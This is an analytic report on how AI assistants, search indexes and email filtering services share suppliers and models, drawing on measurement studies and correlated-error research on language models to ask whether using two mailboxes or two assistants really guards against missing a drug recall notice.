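MacRumors quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, as saying that Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good outputs) and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors concludes that Google's contribution was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and that Apple did not adopt Gemini wholesale. That is a fair reading of his words, but they don't rule out that the models started from Gemini, since a company can use Gemini's outputs to refine any model.

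The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks that require other software. Subramanya said its quality is similar to that of Gemini's frontier models. The newsletter *Apple's AI Reboot* describes the model behind Siri's heaviest requests as a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. It cites a November 2025 Bloomberg report that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for such a model, but neither company has confirmed these terms. If the newsletter is right, Cloud Pro is closer to a fine-tuned copy of Gemini than to a distilled model.

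This evidence best supports a grade of "distilled" for the four smaller models, but the grade for Cloud Pro remains uncertain. Apple could settle the matter by disclosing the origin of the common foundation. Its published tests compare the new models with its own 2025 models. Human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its predecessor on 8.7%. This is a large improvement, but the tests don't measure whether the new model repeats Gemini's mistakes. Researchers have directly studied how distillation affects hidden flaws.

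Apple also depends on outside computers. It trained the models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, but losing access to them would only delay a new model. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, so it needs that cloud to keep working. Apple's two on-device models can work without a cloud, and a program called the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request. If Google's cloud failed, Siri would probably still handle simple tasks on the phone but not the hardest ones.

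Siri mostly answers when asked. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* gives examples such as finding a door code that a friend texted or a lease that a landlord emailed. A user who distrusts the answer can open the original message.

Other models on the phone sort incoming messages. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security analysis, lists 320 model files on a test device running iOS 26.1, including six for filtering text messages and six for categorising mail. They come from an earlier version of the system than the third-generation foundation models, and there is no evidence that they derive from Gemini. Still, if the pharmacist reads her work and private mail in Apple's Mail app, the same categorisation models may sort both accounts, even though different companies host the accounts.

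### Yahoo Scout and Yahoo Mail

Yahoo has been more open about its suppliers. On 27 January 2026 it introduced Scout, an AI service that answers questions using the web and Yahoo's own content. Yahoo (2026) named Claude as Scout's "primary foundational AI model" and said Scout also uses Bing's grounding API, which finds web pages and passes them to a model as the basis for an answer. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) reported the same two suppliers. In March, Liedtke's *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on ‘the white whale of turnarounds’* (2026) still described Yahoo's AI as licensed from Anthropic.

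Microsoft crawls the web and maintains the index Yahoo uses, while Yahoo controls the ranking and the answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Yahoo debuts Scout, an AI search and companion experience*. Yahoo has relied on outside search technology since a 2009 deal with Microsoft. It adds its own news and financial data to Bing's results, along with a database of more than a billion people, places, companies and other entities.

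This mixture makes Scout only partly dependent on Bing. If Bing has never indexed the manufacturer's recall page, Scout can't get the page through the grounding service, but it might still find the recall in a Yahoo News article. If Bing has indexed the page but ranks it low, Yahoo's ranking could move it higher.

Scout is more closely related to Anthropic's own assistant. Siegler, the columnist who left his inbox to three AI assistants, already uses one from Anthropic, so adding Scout would give him different sources but the same family of models. He might not notice the connection from the answers, because Search Engine Land found that Scout's customisation and Yahoo's data make it quite different from searching with Anthropic's product. Yahoo doesn't say which version of Claude it uses, and it may also use other models, since the word "primary" doesn't rule them out.

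It is less clear which model summarises messages in Yahoo Mail. Yahoo presented the summaries as part of the Scout Intelligence Platform, its name for the AI features across its services. Scout runs mainly on Claude, so the summaries may too. But Yahoo did not say this outright in the announcement, and it listed the mail summaries separately from the platform's new features, which suggests they existed before. Yahoo may have kept an older model for them.

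A summary does not stop a message from arriving, whichever model writes it, and the pharmacist can still read the original. The model affects her most when she is busy and reads the summary instead of the email.

### Microsoft, Meta and Proton

Other providers show different ways of getting a model. The arrangements described here date from 2025 or earlier and may have changed since.

Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In September 2025 it began offering Claude as an alternative in parts of the business version, and it has also developed its own models. Copilot gets web results from Bing. An office worker who chose Claude in Copilot and then checked the answer in Yahoo Scout could be using related models and the same search index through products from two rival companies. In email, Copilot mainly summarises and drafts messages, and users can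 still read the originals.

Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, runs on Meta's own models. Users can ask it to summarise unread messages, but WhatsApp delivers those messages whether or not they do. When Meta introduced web answers, it used results from both Google and Bing, so the assistant still depended on other companies' search services.

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. It ran on several openly published models, including some from the French company Mistral, on servers Proton controlled. This protects Lumo's users from an outage at OpenAI or Google. However, any other provider can download the same models, and its assistant could then make almost the same errors as Lumo, even if the two companies used separate servers and had no dealings with each other. Lumo answers questions and helps with documents, but does not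 filter incoming email.

### Who has their own search index?

Building a search index means copying billions of web pages and revisiting them to keep the copies current. Few companies do this on a large scale. Google and Microsoft have the best-known indexes in Western countries. Brave, an American browser company, and Mojeek, a British search company, run smaller ones with their own crawlers (programs that visit and copy web pages).

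Apple also has a crawler, Applebot. According to Apple's documentation, it supplies search results in Siri, Spotlight and Safari and may provide current information for AI answers. Federighi told reporters that questions about current events go to Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company has been building for several years. For the pharmacist, this means Siri depends less on Google for search than for its language model.

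Many other search services license some or all of their results. In 2025, DuckDuckGo took most of its ordinary web links from Bing, although it also had a crawler and specialised sources. Germany's Ecosia used Bing and Google, while France's Qwant used Bing and its own index. The two companies then formed a joint venture to build a European index, which began serving some French searches in 2025. Neither was yet fully independent of its older suppliers.

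Under these arrangements, someone who used Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Copilot was relying on Bing's index for most web pages. The three services could still rank pages differently and so bring up different ones, but none could find a page that Bing lacked unless it had that page from another source.

Licensing also lets one company control the terms on which others can search. In August 2025, Microsoft closed its general-purpose Bing search APIs to most outside developers and directed them to its grounding service, which supplies search results to AI systems. Some large customers kept separate agreements. A small search service that loses its licence may have no affordable replacement, because few companies sell access to an index.

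Separate indexes can still lack the same page. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to skip. Apple says that if the file gives instructions for Google's crawler but doesn't mention Apple's crawler, Applebot, then Applebot follows the instructions for Google's. So if the manufacturer accidentally tells Google's crawler to skip its recall pages, Applebot will skip them too, and both Google Search and Siri may miss the recall.

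A page can also be in the index and still be missing from AI answers. Website owners can add a "nosnippet" tag that stops Apple from using a page's text in generated answers but keeps the page in ordinary search results. A paywall label in the page's code has the same effect. According to PPC Land's *Apple rewrites Applebot rules to feed Siri AI*, both work only for whole pages, so a publisher can't exclude most of an article and leave a safety warning available. If the pharmacist's professional journal labels its recall bulletin as paywalled, she could find the bulletin in search results while Siri's written answer omits the bulletin's contents.

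Siri's answers may be hard to trace to their sources. Search Engine Journal found only one mention of source links in Apple's announcement materials, a sentence in the crawler documentation that says answers "may include" them. Without links, a user can't easily tell whether Siri and another assistant relied on the same page.

### The suppliers by product

The table shows which company supplies each layer and whether users can skip what the model does. In rows marked "unconfirmed since", the date is the last year for which the arrangement is reasonably clear.

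| Provider and product | Function | Can the user skip it? | Model supplier | Web index | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail spam filter | Blocks mail | No | Google, model family undisclosed | none | December 2024 | Wen |
| Gmail AI Inbox | Ranks and summarises mail | Yes, by leaving the view | Google (Gemini) | none | 2026 | Kim; TechRepublic |
| Gmail search | Answers questions about mail | Yes | Google | none | April 2026 | Google |
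| Apple's Siri in iOS 27 | Answers questions about messages and the web | Yes | Apple, partly refined with Gemini outputs | Apple | June 2026 | Apple; MacRumors |
| Apple's message sorting in iOS 26.1 | Filters texts and categorises mail | Partly, by checking the other folders | Models on the phone, origin undisclosed | none | 2026 | *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* |
| Yahoo Scout | Answers questions | Yes | Anthropic (Claude) | Bing | January 2026 | Yahoo |
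| Yahoo Mail | Summarises mail | Yes | Undisclosed, possibly Anthropic | none | January 2026 | Yahoo |
| Microsoft Copilot | Summarises and answers | Yes | OpenAI, with Anthropic in parts of the business version | Bing | 2025 | Unconfirmed since |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Summarises and answers | Yes | Meta | Google and Bing | 2024–2025 | Unconfirmed since |
| Proton Lumo | Answers questions | Yes | Mistral and other makers of open models | Undetermined | 2025 | Unconfirmed since |
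| DuckDuckGo | Ranks web results | Only by searching elsewhere | Undetermined for ranking | Mostly Bing | 2025 | Unconfirmed since |
| Ecosia | Ranks web results | Only by searching elsewhere | Undetermined for ranking | Bing, Google and the index shared with Qwant | 2025 | Unconfirmed since |

The models in these products come from several companies, so it is only loosely true that most providers rely on a few foundation models. A person who picks two assistants from different companies has a fair chance of getting two separately developed models. She is more likely to get the same search index twice if she picks two of the smaller search brands without checking.

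### What remains undisclosed

Google confirms that a language model helps block spam in Gmail but has not said publicly which model family it belongs to, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. If the model is a version of Gemini, a weakness in Gemini could affect both the filter that blocks a recall notice and the assistant the pharmacist asks about it. If Google built the filter's model separately, an attacker might need a different method to defeat each one.

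It is unclear where Apple's common foundation came from and exactly how Cloud Pro relates to Gemini. It is also unclear which model writes Yahoo's mail summaries and which version of Claude powers Scout. Versions matter because two products can both run on Claude while one uses an older release with errors that Anthropic has since corrected. Two products can also start with different versions and become more alike when one company upgrades.

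Products that switch between models are also harder to compare, because a result on one question may not hold for the next. Apple's orchestrator may send one question to a model on the phone and the next to Google's cloud, and an office using Copilot may have models from two suppliers. The pharmacist could compare Siri with a Gemini assistant on an easy question and find different errors, but a hard question might go to Cloud Pro, the Apple model whose relation to Gemini is least clear.

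Companies mostly advertise the models behind features that users can see and choose, such as answers and summaries. The software that blocks messages before delivery often has no visible brand, and it may come from a filtering vendor that serves many mail providers.

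## How much email passes through the same hosts and filtering vendors?

Google and Microsoft receive the mail for more than a third of popular internet domains. Among large American companies, Proofpoint and Mimecast run most of the separate filters that outsiders can identify. The shares are much smaller among all registered domains, so the chance that the pharmacist's two mailboxes share a supplier depends heavily on what kind of organisation runs each one.

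### How a message reaches a mailbox

Suppose the manufacturer emails its recall notice to the pharmacist at her hospital. The manufacturer's mail server takes the hospital's domain, the part of the address after the @, and looks it up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. It finds one or more mail exchanger (MX) records, each listing a server that accepts mail for the domain and a preference number. The sending server tries the lowest number first.

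The listed server is often a gateway that belongs to a filtering vendor. It checks each message for spam, viruses and phishing, may rewrite links, and forwards whatever passes to the mailbox host, the company that stores the mail. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) infer in *They Will See Johnny's Message* that the video-call company Zoom has this arrangement, with Proofpoint's servers receiving the mail for zoom.us and Google holding the mailboxes.

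Several companies can therefore stop the recall before the pharmacist sees it. The manufacturer's own mail service may fail to send it. The gateway may reject it, which normally triggers a bounce notice to the manufacturer, or accept it and then quarantine it, usually without telling the manufacturer. The mailbox host can also reject or quarantine the message, or file it as junk. Hager and Petrlic studied emails that passed every check of the sender's identity but were still rejected, often through temporary errors that the checks had not caused.

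A gateway and a mailbox host both filter the same message, so they do not back each other up as two channels do. The recall has to get past both. If each wrongly blocks 0.5% of genuine mail and their errors are independent, the hospital loses

1 − 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 1%

of its genuine mail. If the two filters always make the same mistakes, it loses only 0.5%. Similar filters are thus better for genuine mail when they sit on the same route, and worse when they sit on two routes that are supposed to protect each other.

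A domain can also list backup servers with higher preference numbers, which the sending server tries when the first server doesn't respond. These help in an outage but not with a silent error, because the sending server never contacts the backup once the first gateway has accepted the recall.

### What MX records leave out

Anyone can look up a domain's MX record, so researchers use these records to measure how concentrated email is. But a record shows only the first stop on the recipient's side. A count based on MX records would list Zoom under Proofpoint and miss Google.

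Server names can also mislead. The University of California, San Diego, directs its mail to a server named under its own domain, ucsd.edu, but Proofpoint runs that server. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) found that names alone identified the right provider for only 40% of a random sample of 200 .com domains with unique MX records. When they also examined the greeting and security certificate each server returned, they were right at least 97% of the time in every sample.

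Some filters don't appear in the MX record. Radicati Group's *Secure Email* (2025), a market survey, includes in its definition of email security products that connect to the mailbox host through an API, a software interface between two services. Cisco sells one version of its filter as a gateway and another that uses journaling, in which the host sends the filter a copy of each message. A hospital can add an API or journaling filter without changing its MX record.

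### Why the counts differ

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) classifies the MX records of about 659,000 popular domains. It was published on RIPE Labs, a website run by Europe's internet address registry. On 18 July 2026, Google Workspace received mail for 21.8% of the domains and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%. Proofpoint was the next named provider, at 1.9%. Park and colleagues scanned popular domains in August and September and found the same three companies in the lead.

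Berezin also found that the share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. The downward trend is credible, but both figures may be too high. He identified providers by server name, so, as he acknowledges, a Proofpoint customer that uses its own name is counted as running its own server. His older data also come from a different list of popular domains. Liu and colleagues identified providers from the servers' greetings and certificates, and found that 11.7% of their popular domains ran their own servers in 2017 and 7.9% in 2021. They studied only domains that stayed popular throughout those years, which may explain part of the difference from Berezin's figures.

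Berezin warns that an outage or a filtering change at Google or Microsoft affects much of the internet at once, and adds that a rejected message is "simply gone". That is true for the recipient, but the sender usually gets a bounce notice and can call the recipient instead. Quarantine is worse in this respect, because both sides may be unaware that a message is missing.

In *State of Email DNS 2026*, Rob (2026) counted 30.3 million domains with mail, about 46 times as many as Berezin counted two months later. Google had 11.97% of these, Microsoft 9.60% and Proofpoint 0.81%, roughly half the shares Berezin found. The two counts are compatible. Rob suggests that most domains belong to small businesses that use whatever mail service came with their website, and his count gives a bakery's domain the same weight as that of a hospital group with 20,000 staff. Resellers may also hide some of Microsoft's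 customers. Rob describes GoDaddy's mail service, which has 4.54% of the domains, as a resold version of Microsoft 365, and including it would raise Microsoft's share to just over 14%.

Using a different denominator can raise these shares. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) gives Google 41% of the million most popular domains, almost twice Berezin's figure for a similar list. But its table shows Google's main mail domain in the records of only 138,000 of them. If about 650,000 domains on the list received mail, as in Berezin's data, Google's share was about 21%. The 41% figure is probably higher because it leaves small mail servers out of the total and counts some Google customers twice.

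National figures can reveal dependence on companies that barely appear in global figures. Seijsener's *From Diversity to Dominance* examined five European country domains and found that the largest host in each was a local company. In 2025, the five largest hosts held 70.1% of Estonian domains with mail but only 29.1% of Slovak ones. An Estonian pharmacist could avoid Google and Microsoft and still have both mailboxes at the same local host.

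These figures count domains rather than people. All of Gmail's ordinary private addresses end in gmail.com, so its more than a billion users count as one domain. The figures are most useful for studying work addresses, and are little help in predicting which private mailbox an employee is likely to have.

### Do two vendors run 91% of company gateways?

A large hospital probably buys email the way a large company does, and large companies rely on gateways much more than small businesses do. In *Two vendors run 91% of the secure email gateway market*, a post on the data vendor CipherCue's site, McCabe (2026) reports looking up the MX records of 2,584 companies registered with the US securities regulator and identifying a supplier for 1,877. Microsoft received mail directly for 818 of these and Google for 149, while 523 used a Proofpoint gateway and 289 used Mimecast.

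The 91% is the combined total for Proofpoint and Mimecast (812) divided by 888. The 888 excludes 44 companies that use Barracuda, which McCabe considers closer to a security product with a mailbox included than to a pure gateway. That exclusion is hard to justify when the question is who filters the mail, and Radicati Group names Barracuda among the leading vendors. Including Barracuda lowers the two leaders' share to 87% (812 of 932), a figure McCabe also gives.

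The 87% is a share only of companies with a visible gateway from a vendor on McCabe's list. The two vendors provide gateways for about 43% of the companies he could identify and about 31% of all the companies he looked up. Some of the 707 unidentified companies may use smaller vendors, and companies whose filters connect by API appear as ordinary customers of Microsoft or Google.

Older data support a weaker version of the claim. In APNIC's table of popular domains, Proofpoint and Mimecast together have about 29,000 entries and Barracuda and Cisco together have about 9,000, so the first two hold about three-quarters of the four vendors' total. Liu and colleagues found that Barracuda was ahead of both Proofpoint and Mimecast among US government domains in 2021. Proofpoint and Mimecast therefore appear to dominate gateways at large American companies, but the exact percentage depends on which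 products count, and it shouldn't be applied to other kinds of organisation.

The table compares the three recent counts. Its last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares, which is the chance that two domains picked at random send their mail first to the same company, whether Google, Microsoft or Proofpoint.

| Count | Domains with mail | Google | Microsoft | Proofpoint | Chance that two share one of these |
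|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob, May 2026 | 30.3 million of all kinds | 11.97% | 9.60% | 0.81% | 2.4% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | About 659,000 popular ones | 21.8% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| McCabe, June 2026 | 1,877 US public companies | 7.9% | 43.6% | 27.9% | 27% |

The true chance of sharing a supplier is higher, because two companies with different gateways may have the same mailbox host behind them. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) analysed mail that thousands of organisations received in January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021. Microsoft hosted all the mailboxes, but 75% of the organisations routed incoming mail through another filtering service first, so an MX count would have counted only about a quarter of them as Microsoft customers.

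All of the organisations were customers of Barracuda, which took part in the research. They had already decided to pay for extra protection, so the 75% is not an estimate for organisations in general.

The same study contains a hint that different filters overlap in what they miss. In January 2020, the organisations without a separate gateway received 55,515 phishing emails. About three-quarters came from network addresses whose phishing also got through to organisations with gateways. These figures cover dangerous mail that filters let in, whereas the pharmacist is more worried about genuine mail that they keep out. The three-quarters figure is also not a co-failure rate, because two emails from one address can be quite different.

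### Companies on the sender's side

The recall email may also pass through several companies on the manufacturer's side, and a recipient's MX record doesn't identify them. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery* (Internet Measurement Conference, 2025), Li, Lu and colleagues reconstructed such routes from the lines that each server adds to an email's header as it passes the message on.

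The headers came from Coremail, a Chinese email provider that serves more than 20,000 organisations. According to their slides, Li and colleagues started with 2.4 billion emails from May to November 2024. They removed spam, emails that failed a check on the sending server, and emails with an incomplete route or no intermediate servers. This left 105 million.

Microsoft handled about 70% of them at some point along the way. The researchers also calculated a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 40%, and they treat anything above 25% as highly concentrated. The index is the sum of squared market shares, similar to the last column of the table.

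In 91% of the emails, the intermediate servers all belonged to one organisation. The remaining 9% passed between organisations, most often from a mail host to a company that adds signatures. Firms such as Exclaimer and CodeTwo insert logos and legal notices into their customers' outgoing mail. A drug recall sent by email can therefore depend on a signature service, because the notice will not arrive if the service loses it.

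The 70% figure is based on 105 million emails, about 4% of those collected, all sent to Coremail's customers, so it does not mean that Microsoft handles 70% of the world's email. A study of mail arriving at American hospitals could produce quite different shares.

The finding matters for the pharmacist because having two mailboxes doesn't protect her from failures on the sender's side. If the manufacturer sends the recall to both addresses, both copies probably leave through the same mail host, signature service and outgoing filter. An error in any of these can stop both copies, even if her hospital and her private provider share no suppliers.

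Intermediaries can also make a false message look genuine. In a campaign called EchoSpoofing, which began around January 2024, attackers sent forged emails through Microsoft's servers to Proofpoint's. Proofpoint's relays accepted mail from Microsoft 365 addresses and sent it on as if it came from the companies that the attackers were impersonating. A recipient who checked the route would have seen two reputable companies on it. According to Li and colleagues, the campaign sent an average of three million phishing emails a day.

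### When a shared filter makes a mistake

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google's search engine attached the warning "This site may harm your computer" to every result. Google uses a list of dangerous sites to decide which results get the warning. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in The Next Web's *Google Broke Because of Human Error!?* (2009) and by other outlets, someone had entered a single slash in an update to that list, and the system interpreted it as matching every web address. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results 'may harm your computer'* (2009) reported that users who clicked on a result got an error message.

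The fault lasted from about 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time. *Google Sees Malware Everywhere* (Miller, 2009) puts it at about 40 minutes. Both can be right, because Google released the update and the fix in stages, so no single user saw the fault for the whole period.

Google's original statement, preserved by CircleID (2009), wrongly said that the list came from StopBadware, a non-profit group. iTnews' *Google glitch puts surfers in a quandary* reported that StopBadware denied responsibility. Google then changed the statement to say that it maintained the list itself.

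Users noticed immediately because it was implausible that every website was dangerous. In a 2009 forum post, *Google message "this site may harm your computer"*, one user describes seeing the warnings on two computers and then trying Yahoo's search, which worked normally. The backup helped because the error was obvious enough to make people look for one. If the update had wrongly listed only the manufacturer's recall page, the pharmacist would have seen one ordinary-looking warning and might well have trusted it.

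The error may also have affected email. *Google Glitches* (2009), a blog post from the same day, mentions unconfirmed reports that Gmail was marking messages as dangerous because of the links in them. If they were right, a single character in one list disrupted both search and email.

Chrome, Firefox and, in most countries, Safari all use Google's list of dangerous sites. Someone who gets a warning in Chrome and opens the page in Firefox for a second opinion may be checking the same list again.

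Mistakes that affect only some messages are harder to notice. Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, had several in 2025 and 2026. In late April 2025, a machine-learning model in its filter began marking genuine mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft said the messages resembled those used in spam attacks, and after about a week it restored an earlier version of the model. That resemblance made the messages hard in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and a rival's filter could have marked some of them as spam too.

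The next error, which began on 5 September 2025, affected both email and messaging. Microsoft's anti-spam engine treated some harmless web addresses as malicious when they appeared inside longer ones, and it wrongly flagged more than 6,000 addresses before Microsoft corrected the error. Exchange Online quarantined some of the emails that contained them, and users could not open the links in either Exchange Online or Teams, Microsoft's messaging app. A hospital that used Exchange Online for email and Teams as its backup would have had the same problem in both.

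On 5 February 2026, a new rule for detecting phishing links led Exchange Online to quarantine genuine mail again, and Microsoft was still dealing with the problem several days later. Administrators could discover such errors from security alerts, the quarantine list or staff complaints. Recipients saw fewer signs of a problem than they would in an outage. By default, only an administrator can release a message that Exchange Online has classified as high-confidence phishing, so a pharmacist who wasn't expecting the recall would have had little chance of finding it herself.

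A filtering supplier can also go out of business. Cyren sold spam and malware detection that other companies built into their own products, including the mail servers MDaemon and SmarterMail. In February 2023 it ran out of money, dismissed its staff and went into liquidation. Companies that used its technology had to replace it at short notice, and some had no replacement until they could release a new version of their software. Many of the people whose mail Cyren filtered had probably never heard of it.

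When a filter loses its supplier, it will usually let more spam through, but this doesn't hide warnings. A failed blocklist can instead block legitimate mail, because mail servers often check these lists over the internet each time a message arrives. ORDB, a list of servers that spammers could misuse, closed in December 2006, but some administrators never removed it from their settings. In March 2008, its operators changed it to answer every query as if the sender were on the list. Mail servers that still relied on it began rejecting all incoming mail, whichever company had made their software, so their administrators found out quickly.

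A single wrong entry attracts much less attention. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which thousands of addresses at cloud companies were put on blocklists for sending spam and stayed there for 20 to 30 days on average. Cloud companies reassign these addresses to new customers. If the pharmacist's professional association rents a server whose address is still on a blocklist because a previous customer sent spam, every mail host that rejects messages based on that list alone will refuse its recall bulletin. For those hosts, β for this error is 1. Other hosts treat a listing as one of many signals, and some will deliver the bulletin anyway.

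## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies get the same questions wrong much more often than independent models would, and when two of them are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The evidence comes mainly from studies using exam-style questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for the filters and assistants that handle real mail. The same studies show that a second model catches some of the first one's errors, and that some pairs of models do this much better than others.

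### How often two wrong answers match

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing answers from two public leaderboards that rank AI models. The first, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both got wrong and counted how often their wrong answers matched.

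When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random picks among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 12.7%, which is lower because most of the questions have ten options. Nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance on HELM, and every pair did on Hugging Face.

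Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair match more often. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. Two models from the same company matched 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often, whichever companies had made them. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6).

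Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, a question about a drug dose might include an option with the right number but the wrong unit, and careful people would choose it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the rise in agreement that Kim and colleagues found as accuracy increased, even if the models were not becoming more alike. If the key is wrong on a few questions, two perfect models would both give the true answer to each and be marked wrong, so their recorded errors would agree 100% of the time. As models improve, such questions make up more of their recorded errors.

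Google's text-unicorn model and Palmyra X v3, a model from the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Tempting wrong answers and errors in the answer key can't explain such a high figure, because other pairs of models answered the same questions and matched far less often. The most likely cause seems to be some kind of undisclosed sharing.

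These shared mistakes make it riskier to have one assistant check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those weaker than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that the grader would also have given were marked correct. If the pharmacist asks a second assistant to check the first one's dose calculation, it will miss an error caused by a misconception they share.

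*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

However, a match rate doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. This matters for mail filters, which mostly choose between two outcomes. If two filters both misjudge a genuine message, both block it, so their errors always match. The pharmacist needs to know how often both filters misjudge the same message.

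### How many opinions are nine models worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint errors directly. He gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, partly because Kohli chose many on which people disagree.

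He summarised their joint errors with a correlation, ρ. For two models that each err with probability p,

ρ = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The measure is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err together. It averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs of models. At an error rate of 32.5%, both models in a typical pair were therefore wrong on about 19% of the items, compared with 10.6% if their errors were independent.

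The correlation can be converted into an effective number, the number of fully independent models that would give the same benefit as the correlated group. Suppose that n models each give an estimate with error variance σ², and that every two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

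With m independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

Consistent with this number, the panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, unanimous errors would almost never happen.

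Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. Even when Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number was 1.93. Rewording the instructions barely changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

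People did better than models by this measure. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels and found effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the comparison favours people, because their most common answer defines what is correct, so a mistake that most of them share isn't counted.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), although fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, no label had majority support among people, so it is doubtful that those items have a right answer. The other 29 are still far too many to be a coincidence.

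The effective number describes how much a group gains from averaging or voting. The chance of receiving a warning depends instead on the co-failure rate, which is how often every model is wrong at once. Two independent models that each have an error rate of 32.5% would both fail on 10.6% of the items, and three would all fail on 3.4%. Kohli's nine models all failed on 5.1%, so they were worth between two and three independent models by this measure too. The two measures can differ widely in other cases.

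### Why pairwise correlation does not determine the co-failure rate

Imagine three mail filters and four genuine messages. The table shows which filters block each message in two different cases.

| Message | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Filters 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Filters 1 and 2 | Filter 1 |
| 3 | Filters 1 and 3 | Filter 2 |
| 4 | Filters 2 and 3 | Filter 3 |

In both cases, each filter blocks two of the four messages, and any two filters share exactly one blocked message. Two independent filters would be expected to both block a quarter of the messages (½ × ½ = ¼), so the correlation is zero for every pair. Comparing the filters two at a time therefore cannot distinguish case A, where every message gets through at least one filter, from case B, where every filter blocks message 1 and nobody receives it.

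The example follows a proof in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). Chen calls the underlying mathematics classical and applies it to the common practice of judging a group of AI models by their average pairwise correlation.

In practice, joint failures are likely to resemble case B, because nearly all models fail on some of the same items, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of varying difficulty. Suppose that every model errs on the same 5% of items, and that each errs independently on 20% of the rest. Each model then errs on 24% of all items. A pair errs together on 8.8%, which gives a correlation of only 1/6. By the earlier formula, ten such models have an effective number of 4, and four independent models with a 24% error rate would all fail on 0.3% of items. But the ten models all fail on 5%, about 15 times as many. Adding models can't reduce this below 5%, just as extra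 channels can't bring the failure rate below βp in the beta-factor model.

### When all 67 models fail

Chen also measured the size of the effect by testing 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics problems for which they had to work out the answer themselves. All 67 models missed 17 of the 330 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

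Chen used a standard statistical model from finance to calculate the rate that pairwise correlation would have predicted. It assumes that each AI model has a hidden score on each problem and errs when the score falls below a threshold. He estimated the correlations between these scores from how often pairs of models erred together. The predicted rate was 2.1%, or about seven problems, and the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using each pair's correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The method was accurate for two models, but it underestimated the rate by more as he added models.

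An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the factor at 32 because he used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks instead of the correlation between hidden scores. He corrected the figure and describes the mistake in the paper. The remaining excess is much smaller, and estimates like this depend heavily on the method.

Chen's other tests show that joint failure depends on what the models have to do.

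| Task | Models | Items | Items that every model missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
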